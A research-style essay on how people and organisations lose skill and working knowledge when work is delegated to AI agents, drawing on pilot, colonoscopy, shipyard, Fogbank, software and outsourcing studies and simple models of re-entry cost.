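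Arthur and his colleagues also found that people lost more skill on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, than on physical ones (1.15 standard deviations against 0.75). The loss was also far larger when the test measured accuracy than when it measured speed (1.02 against 0.33). If the same is true of billing, a returning engineer might work almost as fast as before but make more mistakes, and a firm that only timed her would miss most of the loss. Tatel cautions that the two measures are hard to compare, because people can work faster by accepting more errors.

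Later analyses show that skills fade, but they differ on how closely the loss follows the time a skill goes unused. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results relevant to workplace training, puts the average loss at only 0.38 standard deviations and reports no clear linear relationship with time. Tatel's own analysis, published in a journal as *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), draws on 457 reports and finds a steady decline. Without regular use, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and in speed after about 13 months. But it covers only skills that involve physical movement, such as surgical procedures, so its figures don't apply directly to someone who checks accounts or code.

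### Airline pilots without their automation

Pilots make a useful comparison because cockpit computers have taken over both physical and mental parts of their job. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown 17,844 hours on average, 623 of them in the previous year. They were still flying regularly, but automation had been doing much of it for them.

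Casner and colleagues described the pilots' hand-flying skill as mostly intact but a little rusty. In one part of the test, the pilots flew towards the airport without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. They went off course on one of 48 assignments and strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on seven. With the autopilot on, the figures were zero and four. Only two of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised flying without these aids.

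The pilots did worse when they had to navigate by radio beacon and chart, without the flight management computer that normally tracks the route. All but one remembered how to tune the equipment. But seven misjudged the point where a pilot who cannot land must break off the approach, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Pilots typically failed to check the chart to work out where the aircraft was and what had to happen next.

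The researchers then disabled the system that warns of instrument faults and introduced three faults of their own.

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots who diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

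Noticing a fault often didn't prevent its consequences. Twelve pilots followed the lagging altimeter until they had left their assigned altitude, including all five who had not looked at another altimeter. In the airspeed test, 15 of the 16 continued until the stall warning went off, and half the pilots set it off four times or more. Pilots who sometimes practised such faults in their airline's refresher training did no better.

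Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) treats a 38% failure rate among airline pilots as a 38% fall in ability, assuming that nearly all would once have passed. This is plausible for pilots who trained on the old equipment, but nobody has checked it. A 1971 experiment provides better evidence that thinking skills fade faster than manual ones. Mengelkoch and two colleagues trained people to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees' control of the aircraft had declined little, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight.

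The 747 pilots whose thoughts wandered more often during the session also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suspect that these pilots had stopped following what the computer did on ordinary flights and so lost the skill. Inattentive people may instead navigate badly whatever their habits.

Most work that people delegate to an AI agent is more like navigating a plane than flying it by hand. A billing engineer, for example, needs little physical skill. She has to keep track of a process, know what should come next and work out why two records disagree, and these abilities seem to need the most practice to retain.

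### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The most cited evidence on AI itself comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the video screen, and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

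Before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5) was statistically significant, and remained so after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

However, this was an observational study, and the two groups of patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. For more than a third of the patients, the researchers did not know the reason for the examination. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study period rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting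 the bowel, so they could not tell whether the doctors had begun to hurry.

Another of their results makes a change in patients or working conditions more plausible. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. In randomised trials, such software has raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points. Either the doctors' own detection had declined too much for the software to make up for it, or there were fewer adenomas to find in the second period. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% was not significant after adjustment, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

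Critics have also questioned what a real decline would mean. In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have moved their attention from scanning each frame to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In reply, three members of the original team agreed that their work was meant to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched for direct evidence that AI had reduced clinicians' unaided performance and found only the original study.

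The best test since then suggests the opposite. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
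|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Unaided performance might therefore decline while doctors use AI regularly and recover once they stop, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill.

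The Norwegian trial could also have missed a loss of skill, because it did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm. The Polish doctors' rate of finding advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, had not fallen either, so both results could be correct if AI mainly weakens the detection of small growths. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing measurable from the software, so they may never have relied on it much.

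A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors for three years. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who already found many adenomas continued to improve in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the study took place at a single centre and involved the software's developers. Three years of ordinary experience could also have hidden a small loss of skill.

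Together, the colonoscopy studies suggest that a temporary decline is possible but don't establish a lasting one. They also test something much milder than delegating a whole domain, which would leave a person with no practice at the work. Every doctor still steered the instrument, watched the screen and decided what to remove, and those in Poland and Japan also kept doing examinations without AI throughout.

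### Relearning and the savings effect

People usually relearn a skill they seem to have lost faster than they first learned it, which psychologists call the savings effect. Ebbinghaus demonstrated it with memorised material, and other early researchers found it in physical skills by experimenting on themselves. Tatel describes how Edgar Swift learned to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained in 11 days. A researcher from another typing experiment tested himself again after 25 years and once more after 50, when he was over 80. In these early studies, people at first performed worse than they had at the end of training, but they recovered in less time than they had taken to learn.

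Swift's retraining took about a fifth as long as his original training. One man's typing is no basis for predicting how long an accountant needs, but at that ratio a skill that took two years to learn would still take almost five months to recover. A firm preparing for an audit next year could wait that long, but a firm that must pay its staff on Friday could not. Margondai and colleagues expect people who delegate work to AI to show the normal savings in relearning time, but argue that in aviation, medicine and other urgent work the delay is itself the failure, because people perform badly just when others need them.

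Skill tests can hide this delay. Tatel warns that people start to relearn during the test, so an average over many attempts makes the loss look smaller than it was on the first. For example, an engineer might trace ten practice faults and do well overall because the last seven went smoothly, but only her performance on the first would matter in an emergency.

Park and colleagues are more pessimistic about recovery. In their mathematical model, people learn faster the more skill they already have, so someone whose ability has fallen almost to zero recovers extremely slowly, even if the AI is removed. But the model represents a person's ability by a single number, so it treats a former expert who has forgotten nearly everything the same as a beginner, although the savings effect suggests that the former expert would learn much faster. The prediction of near-permanent dependence follows from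 this assumption, and no one has observed such dependence in people who stopped using AI.

### People who never learned the work

The savings effect doesn't help a person who never learned the work. Suppose the billing firm hires an engineer a year after the agent took over, and she has only ever read its summaries and approved its changes. If the agent fails, she has to learn the work from scratch, even though she may have the same job title as a colleague who used to do it by hand. If the firm estimates the time needed to resume oversight from how quickly that colleague relearns the work, it will badly underestimate how long she needs.

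Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result on hand-flying assumes that pilots first master the skill, and that reducing this part of training could invalidate the result. All 16 pilots in the study had considerable practice in flying by basic instruments early in their careers. Bainbridge had the same worry about plant operators who would never run a process by hand.

Some evidence suggests that people learn less when AI gives them the answer. Shen and Tamkin found this in programmers who used an AI assistant to work with an unfamiliar library. Park and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than others on later exams without it. The loss disappeared with a version that gave hints instead of answers. In the letters about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov raise a similar concern about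 medical trainees, arguing that those who learn with detection software may wait for its markings and never develop a systematic way of searching.

But AI can also help beginners, at least when they still do the work. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had learned colonoscopy with and without AI. Those who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality. The study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so other differences between them could explain the result. It is still a useful counterexample, because software that points out a growth while a trainee searches may help the trainee learn. The new engineer gets no such practice at searching when an agent finds and fixes billing faults overnight.

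Besides time, a beginner needs cases of manageable difficulty and someone who can tell her when she is wrong. Routine faults used to provide these cases, but the agent now handles them. The faults that still reach her are likely to be the ones the agent could not solve, which are poorly suited to a beginner.

### Whether judgement lasts longer than the ability to do the work

An overseer may only need to judge the work, and the ability to judge it may fade more slowly than the ability to do it. People generally find it easier to recognise something than to produce it from memory, and spotting a wrong invoice is partly recognition. A retired bookkeeper might see at once that a total looks odd, long after she has forgotten how to prepare the accounts.

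The pilots' results only partly support this hope. Almost all of them noticed each instrument fault, but fewer compared the faulty instrument with the others, and only nine worked out what was wrong with the heading indicator. The ability to notice a problem may therefore outlast the ability to diagnose it, and informed oversight requires both. The faults were also fairly conspicuous to a pilot who was flying at the time, whereas a wrong charge among thousands of correct ones would be much harder to notice.

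The colonoscopy studies give another hint, because they involve both judgement, in finding a growth on a screen, and manual skill, in guiding the instrument. In the Polish study, detection fell, but the doctors still reached the end of the large bowel in about 99% of examinations. The researchers did not test whether this completion rate had changed, because so few examinations were incomplete. The fall in detection may also have had other causes.

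Arthur and his colleagues' comparison of cognitive and physical tasks also doesn't show whether judging and doing fade at different rates. Preparing accounts and checking them are both cognitive, so the two skills could fade at the same rate in office work even if they differ in a cockpit. To find out, researchers would have to keep people who were once good at both away from the work for the same length of time, then ask some to do it and others to find planted errors in it. None of the studies of pilots, doctors or trainees made that comparison.

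## How organisations lose working knowledge

An engineer who has kept all her skill may still return to a firm that has lost the working knowledge needed to run its own billing. Before the agent took over billing, she and the bookkeeper met every Monday to go through disputed invoices, and she knew whom to ring at the payment provider when a refund got stuck. The meetings stopped once the agent began settling the disputes, and her contact at the provider has since changed jobs.

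### Knowledge that no single person holds

Much of what an organisation knows lies in its routines, the regular ways people do a job together. Each person may understand only their own part. A clerk might send an engineer a list of new accounts on the 28th of every month because she always has, unaware that the engineer uses it to catch wrong tax codes. Some knowledge lies in informal contacts, and some lies outside the firm, such as with a supplier that has quietly corrected the same mistake in the firm's orders for years.

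People also remember who knows what, which the psychologist Daniel Wegner called transactive memory. In 1995 Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote taught students to assemble a radio, either in groups of three or individually. When the students later built one as a group, those who had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer errors. In follow-up work, people who had trained in one group and then moved to another lost this advantage, although their training was the same. A firm that splits its billing team across other departments may therefore lose working knowledge even if nobody resigns.

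Equipment and procedures can hold knowledge too. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) studied a car plant that added a second shift some weeks after starting a new production year. The second shift started with about as few defects per car as the first shift had reached by then, so the plant itself must have retained much of what the first shift had learned.

Organisational forgetting is the loss of working knowledge, and its causes call for different remedies. Turnover removes people who know the work, though the firm may still be able to contact them. Disuse weakens the knowledge of those who stay, and routines deteriorate when nobody performs them. The firm may also lose its records or never have kept any. Delegating a domain to an AI agent leads first to disuse, then to turnover if the firm decides it no longer needs the people who did the work.

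### Estimates from shipyards and an aircraft factory

The best-known estimates come from manufacturing, where lost knowledge shows up as extra hours of labour. During the Second World War, American yards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of nearly identical design, and the hours needed for each ship fell as the yards gained experience. Economists describe this with a learning curve:

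hours for the next ship = A × K^(−b)

Here K is the yard's experience, A is the hours needed when K equals one, and b measures how quickly experience reduces the hours. In the simplest version, K is the number of ships built so far, so it can only grow. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, allowed it to shrink:

K this month = λ × K last month + ships built last month

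Researchers estimated the retention rate λ, the share of experience that survives from one month to the next, at roughly 0.75 and concluded that knowledge gained through production fades rapidly.

*Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) applied the same idea to the L-1011, a three-engined airliner that Lockheed built in the 1970s and early 1980s. When orders slumped in the middle of the programme, the labour needed for each aircraft rose again, which a learning curve based on total output cannot explain. Benkard estimated that about 96% of experience was retained from one month to the next. Compounded over a year without production, that rate leaves roughly 60% of the original experience.

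| Study | Kept each month | Left after three months | Left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, Liberty ships | 75% | 42% | 3% |
| Benkard, L-1011 | 96% | 88% | 61% |

With a difference of 21 percentage points in monthly retention, the yard would lose nearly all its working knowledge within a year, while the factory would keep most of its own. These yearly figures apply the monthly rates to a year-long stoppage, but the researchers inferred those rates from rises and falls in output at sites that were still producing.

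Losing a given percentage of experience also does not raise labour by the same percentage. If a factory's hours per unit fall by 20% each time its experience doubles (b ≈ 0.32), losing 39% of its experience would raise the labour needed for the next unit by about 17%. Losing 97% would roughly triple it. Even that pessimistic estimate would not return the factory to its first-day productivity if it had built up a lot of experience beforehand.

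Later research casts doubt on the shipyard figure. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used primary records from the US National Archives to account for changes in what each yard was building. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar ship may need more hours even if it has forgotten nothing. The new estimates of forgetting were much smaller and "may well be zero". *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) had already found that estimates of the yards' learning changed once the data included investment in new equipment, and that part of the rise in productivity came from building lower-quality ships. Some of the apparent forgetting may also have had other causes.

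Strikes offer another check, because production workers stay away while managers remain. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem* describes economists' research on strikes during the production of two airliners, the L-1011 and the MD-80. Costs rose slightly around the strikes and soon returned to their usual level. The economists point out that supervisors and managers took the strikers' places on the line, which would have kept the organisation's knowledge in use. A strike is therefore a milder test than delegation, after which managers may know no more than anyone else because only the agent has been doing the work.

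These studies' estimates for the same Liberty ships range from a loss of nearly everything within a year to no loss at all, so they don't provide a rate that a firm could apply to its accounts department. They also measure how efficiently an organisation does its work, and provide little evidence about whether anyone in it could judge someone else's work.

### Relearning how to make Fogbank

A well-documented case of costly recovery involves Fogbank, the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear weapons, including the Navy's W76 submarine warhead. In the early 1990s the government decided to stop making Fogbank and dismantle the plant. In 2000 it began a programme to extend the W76's life and found that it needed Fogbank again.

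*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) lost knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads. The NNSA had kept few records of how workers made it in the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained of the old facilities.

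NNSA recognised the danger from the start. It planned to open a new plant in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process before full production, and to have staff practise at the pilot plant in the meantime. It also considered an easier substitute but dropped the idea for three reasons. It was confident of repeating what it had done before, computer models could not yet show that the substitute would work in the same way, and the Navy preferred a material with a record of successful tests. An internal report on an earlier warhead had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

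Most of the plan then fell behind schedule. NNSA moved money away from the pilot plant in 2003 and restored some of it a year later. The new plant opened about a year late, after an unrealistic construction schedule and a dispute over which safety rules applied. It was the first new manufacturing facility at the site in 30 years, so the organisation was also out of practice at building plants. In March 2007 the final batches of Fogbank had problems. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was finished a year later.

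GAO put the overrun at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million on the production problems, $23 million on the substitute it had revived in 2007, and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby and its technicians in practice. Some popular accounts count the $23 million twice and report $92 million.

The Los Alamos National Laboratory described the fault in a 2009 article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, which TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, and their version of the material was purer than the original. But Fogbank worked as intended only if it contained a certain impurity. The old process had happened to leave enough of it behind, and nobody had written down that it mattered because nobody had known. Once the new team worked this out, they changed the process to put the impurity back, and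 NNSA recertified production in 2008.

In a set of questions and answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denies that it lost the recipe for Fogbank. It attributes the trouble to building a complex production line from nothing, and concedes that losing experienced staff made this harder. Its view has some merit, because the original workers did not know about the impurity and so could not have forgotten it. But if they had still been running the old plant, they would have gone on making good Fogbank without needing to know, because the working knowledge was in the plant and its routine, both of which the government dismantled.

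The timing also suggests that forgetting caused only part of the delay. NNSA had allowed two years to relearn the process. The plant opened around spring 2006 and successful production began in spring 2008, so the original estimate was about right, although Code Blue may have sped up the work. GAO notes that the plant's late start matched the warhead's one-year delay almost exactly. The $69 million is therefore an imprecise measure of what lost knowledge costs, because better project management might have avoided much of it and it excludes whatever NNSA had already budgeted for relearning.

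The same audit covers the B61 bomb, whose problems bear more directly on oversight. The Air Force had an officer to oversee NNSA's work on the bomb. According to Air Force officials, he lacked the technical and managerial expertise to do so, and the Air Force did not object to missing tests until most of the testing was over. NNSA also spent time and money testing the bomb under conditions set in the 1960s that the military no longer used, because the requirement was still on paper and people had stopped asking whether anyone needed it.

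### Tacit knowledge

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons depend on knowledge that documents cannot preserve. Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb* gives their definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store and copy. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody could. People usually acquire it by working beside someone who has it, or by long trial and error.

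MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on interviews with nuclear weapons designers, who said their work depended heavily on judgement. Young designers developed that judgement under older ones, and tests showed them when they were wrong. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if a generation of designers dies without training successors, its tacit knowledge is lost, even if every blueprint survives. A later team would have to go through "a process of learning akin to the original invention", as an article in The Independent put it. Nuclear weapons could in this sense be uninvented, although people could invent them again.

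Fogbank partly supports the argument. The new team did not get to a working product from records alone, and no document contained the missing element. But they did not have to repeat the original invention, because they had historical records and a pilot plant and knew that their predecessors had succeeded. They also came to explain the process better than the people who first ran it, so knowledge that had been tacit, or had not existed, became explicit. An organisation that has to relearn something may therefore understand it better than before.

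Software depends less on tacit knowledge in one respect, because the code is a complete record of the instructions the computer follows, and an engineer can run it to see what happens. Most industrial processes have no such record. But code also depends on conditions outside it. A billing run might produce correct invoices only because it starts at 2 a.m., after the bank has posted the previous day's payments, and the code may not mention this. The code also often omits the reasons behind a design, which Naur argued programmers carry in their heads.

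### Software projects after their main developers leave

Open-source projects keep their code and history public, so researchers can study what happens when the people who know a system best leave. In 2019 Guilherme Avelino and three colleagues examined 1,932 popular projects on GitHub. They identified each project's core developers using the "truck factor", the smallest number of people whose departure would leave the project in serious trouble. In 315 projects (16%), all of these developers had left. Of those projects, 128 (41%) survived because new core developers took over.

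The other 59% did not recover, though not necessarily because they had become impossible to understand. Volunteers may have lost interest, or a better product may have replaced the old one. The new maintainers who answered a survey had mostly joined because they used the software themselves, and they usually knew that the project was at risk. They said their main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the official code, rather than difficulty understanding it. However, the survey went only to people who had become maintainers, so it missed anyone who gave up because they could not understand the code.

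Companies can assign a successor instead of waiting for a volunteer, but departures harm them too. Audris Mockus (2010) found that customers of a large commercial software project were more likely to report defects in code affected by recent departures. Peter Rigby and colleagues (2016) counted the files that departing developers left without an owner in Google's Chrome browser and in a project at the telecommunications company Avaya. The worst losses in the projects' histories were more than three times the average. A firm that plans for ordinary staff turnover may therefore be badly unprepared when two or three central people leave together.

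How long a newcomer takes to become fully productive depends on how productivity is measured. Minghui Zhou and Mockus (2010) followed developers who joined existing commercial projects. The number of tasks these developers completed each month levelled off within a few months in small and medium projects, and after up to a year in a large one. But the newcomers were getting easier tasks at first. When the researchers adjusted for difficulty, productivity was still rising at the end of the three years they measured, and so was the importance of the tasks. A new engineer on the billing system might close tickets at a normal rate within a few months but need years more before colleagues would trust her to redesign the ledger.

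Those newcomers had colleagues to learn from. If nobody at the firm has followed the billing for two years, a new engineer can learn only from the agent and whatever records it has kept.

### Bringing outsourced work back in-house

Outsourcing resembles delegation to an agent more closely than staff turnover does, because the work continues but the organisation no longer does it. Bringing the work back in-house, which researchers call backsourcing, requires people who can do it. The organisation may also have to wait for the contract to expire, pay to end it early, or negotiate for access to systems and documents that the supplier controls.

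When an organisation takes back outsourced work, the staff who did it can sometimes return too. In December 2002 JPMorgan Chase signed a seven-year agreement, reportedly worth $5 billion, for IBM to run much of its computing. About 4,000 employees and contractors were to move to IBM. The bank cancelled the agreement in September 2004, after merging with Bank One, and arranged to take about 4,000 people back. Less than two years had passed, and the bank could re-employ many of the people who had run its systems throughout.

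The British tax authority had relied on outsiders to run its computing for much longer. One of its predecessors, the Inland Revenue, outsourced the work in 1994, and a later contract, Aspire, was due to end in 2017. In January 2015 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee warned that once the authority had secured funding for a replacement, it would have only two years to recruit the skills and buy the services it needed. The committee had little confidence that the authority would manage the change successfully. After two decades of outsourcing, the authority had to rebuild its ability to run its systems, specify what it wanted and judge what suppliers offered.

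The two cases differ in many ways besides the length of the absence, so they cannot show that time alone made the return harder. They do show why it matters where the knowledgeable people are when the contract ends. A clause that lets a customer hire the supplier's staff can be more useful than manuals.

### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

An AI agent does not retire, so if it has kept adequate records, engineers can question it at any time about a change it made a year ago. Its account may be unreliable, but it can find the relevant code and documents in minutes. As long as the agent remains available, the missing-expert problem is much milder than it was for NNSA with Fogbank.

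An AI agent's working knowledge may not remain available. What the agent worked out in one session may be missing from the next, because a model works from its context, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. A supplier can also retire a model and replace it with a new version, which can read the same code and notes and may well be more capable, but did not take part in the earlier work. A change of model can replace every agent in a firm on the same day, whereas experienced employees usually leave one at a time and with notice.

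A more capable replacement can cause failures when the work depends on an accident of the old version, as happened with the purer Fogbank. Suppose the old agent always sent refunds in small batches, and the payment provider rejects large ones without an error message. Nobody wrote a rule about batch size, because the old agent just happened to work that way. A faster successor sends all the refunds at once, and some never go through. The firm then has to discover that the provider requires small batches, a requirement it had met for two years without knowing.

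The firm also has less to fall back on than JPMorgan did. If it loses access to the agent through a dispute, a price rise or the supplier's collapse, it cannot hire supplier staff who know its billing, because there are none. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, reduces the risk of losing access because the firm can keep the old version on its own computers for as long as it likes. But keeping the model does not preserve the Monday meeting, the contact at the payment provider or the bookkeeper's memory of old promises.

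## How the cost grows with time

The longer the billing firm leaves its agent alone, the more its staff forget, but the cost of resuming oversight does not necessarily keep rising. An engineer can forget only what she once knew, and even if she forgets all of it, she can still study the system as a newcomer would. There are too few direct measurements to plot this cost against months of delegation, but simple models can show what would have to be true for it to grow without limit, level off or jump. All figures for the billing firm below are invented for illustration.

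### Catching up on unread changes

Suppose the agent makes c changes a day and the engineer can absorb r changes a day, which means understanding each one well enough to judge it. After T days away she has cT changes to read. If the agent pauses while she reads them, she needs

catch-up days = cT / r

If the agent keeps working, it adds c new changes on each day she spends reading, so the backlog shrinks by only r − c a day:

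catch-up days = cT / (r − c)

If an agent makes 20 changes a day and its overseer is away for 30 days, she returns to 600 changes. Reading 50 a day, she needs 12 days to catch up if the agent pauses and 20 if it keeps working. If the agent makes changes at least as fast as she can read them, she never catches up while it is running.

In both formulas, doubling the time away doubles the time needed to catch up. The agent's speed has a larger effect. At 40 changes a day, catching up after a month away takes 24 days if the agent is paused and 120 if it keeps running. At 45 changes a day, catching up while it runs takes 270 days. A firm that upgrades to a faster agent could therefore make catching up take much longer, even if nobody stays away longer. A tool that helps the engineer read faster shortens the catch-up time.

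The formulas treat every change as equal and separate, so they can overestimate or underestimate the catch-up time. If the agent revised the refund rule eleven times, she may need to understand only the latest version. But some changes make sense only in combination, and 600 changes form nearly 180,000 possible pairs. Most pairs will be unrelated, but their number roughly quadruples when the number of changes doubles. If even a small, constant share of pairs matters, the catch-up time will grow faster than the time away.

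### When a fresh start is cheaper

Instead of reading the history, the engineer could study the system as it is now, which might take 60 days. If she has been away for 150 days, reading the history with the agent paused also takes 60 days (20 × 150 / 50). After a longer absence, studying the current system is faster.

The break-even point is still an absence of 150 days if the agent keeps working while she catches up. During 60 days of fresh study, the agent makes another 1,200 changes, which she clears in 40 more days at a net rate of 30 a day, for a total of 100 days. Reading the whole history after 150 days away would also take 100 days at that rate.

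After five months, the time she needs to catch up in this example depends on the size of the system rather than on how long she was away. If the system grows by 2% a month, a fresh study would take 76 days after one year and about 97 after two. That rise is much slower than in the first five months, when each extra month away added 12 days of reading.

This ceiling applies only to what she can learn from the present system. If the reason for a rule is recorded only in an old message about a change, she may miss it by skipping the history.

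### The Bun port

The number of changed lines can be a very poor guide to how much a person has to relearn. Bun is a tool for building and running JavaScript programs, and until 2026 it was about 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig. Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate it into another language, Rust, in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner discloses that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

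According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner divided the code for the port among four working copies, each with 16 Claude agents. The agents translated it in about two days, and each batch of changes went through two adversarial reviews. The result did not compile at first, and Claude spent roughly 12 more hours fixing about 1,600 errors.

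Someone who could carefully read 2,000 lines a day (another invented figure) would need about 268 days to read a program of that length. If every line counted as a change to absorb, catching up after 11 days away would take more than a working year. An engineer who knew the Zig version would surely need far less time, because Sumner chose a mechanical port that changed the program's behaviour as little as possible, and checked it with Bun's existing tests. She would need to know Rust and learn where the two languages required different solutions, but she could still use her knowledge of the old design. For example, if she knew which part of the old program installed packages, she could look for its counterpart in the new one.

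Sumner also directed the port throughout, so it was not a delegation period like the billing firm's. It shows how fast agents can rewrite a large program's code while keeping the design that people remember.

By contrast, a billing agent could change twenty lines and make the system suspend accounts for late invoices instead of failed payments. The engineer would recognize nearly all the code but be wrong about when accounts are suspended. An estimate of re-entry cost should therefore use c to count the decisions that alter how a system behaves or how its parts fit together. Lines of code are easier to count, but a firm that relies on them would overestimate the re-entry cost after a port like Bun's and underestimate it after a change like the new suspension rule.

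### A law for losing and regaining skill

Skill has a natural ceiling too, because a person can at worst return to being a beginner. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, use a simple law for skill in an economic model of how much AI a firm or worker chooses to use:

dS/dt = k[Smax(1 − u) − S]

Here S is the person's skill, Smax is the level she could reach through unaided practice, u is the share of the work she gives to AI, and k sets the speed of both learning and forgetting. The left side is the rate at which her skill changes. Her skill moves towards a target, Smax(1 − u), and changes faster the further it is from that target. The target is Smax if she does all the work herself and zero if she delegates all of it.

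Take an engineer at full skill, with Smax = 1 and k = 0.1 a month, who delegates everything for T months. Her skill falls to e^(−0.1T). When she goes back to working unaided, the gap between her skill and her potential closes at the same rate. For any absence longer than about a month, the time she needs to get back to 90% is

months of practice = ln[10(1 − e^(−0.1T))] / 0.1

| Months away | Skill left | Months of practice to regain 90% |
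|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0 |
| 3 | 74% | 9.5 |
| 6 | 55% | 15.1 |
| 12 | 30% | 19.4 |
| 24 | 9% | 22.1 |
| No limit | 0% | 23.0 |

After one year away, she needs more than 19 months of practice. A second year away adds less than three months to that, and the total never exceeds about 23 months, however long she stays away.

The figures depend heavily on k, which nobody has measured for this kind of work. In their illustrations, Caosun and Aral mostly use 0.3 a year, a quarter of the rate in the table. At that rate, an engineer who had been away for three months would still have 93% of her skill and need no retraining to reach the 90% mark. But after a year away she would need 3.2 years of retraining, and the ceiling on retraining time would be 7.7 years. Under this law, skills that fade slowly decline little during short absences but take very long to rebuild after long ones.

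The law's estimate of more than nine months to recover from a three-month absence seems too high. The law uses one speed for forgetting, learning and relearning, so it omits the savings effect. If the engineer relearned five times as fast as the law assumes, close to the ratio in Edgar Swift's typing experiment, she would need 1.9 months to recover from the same absence. Her recovery time would still level off as absences grew longer, but at 4.6 months, much lower than the law predicts.

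Caosun and Aral also assume that using AI always reduces skill on balance, and they represent skill as a single number. They acknowledge that someone who delegates routine coding might get better at designing systems or evaluating AI output. An engineer who returned with those abilities might be slower at tracing a payment fault by hand but quicker at deciding where to look.

### A claimed tipping point

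Park and colleagues predict something more abrupt. Their model of AI dependence has two equations, one for human capability and one for delegation:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

H is human capability and D is the share of tasks delegated, both between 0 and 1. K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H. In the first part of the upper equation, people learn at rate α from the tasks they still do, faster when they already know something and more slowly as they approach mastery. The small number ε, usually 0.01, lets learning restart when H is 0. In the second part, people forget at a rate set by β, and they forget faster as they delegate more. In the lower equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond. They also follow others, where D̄ is the average level of delegation around them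 and δ is the strength of social pressure.

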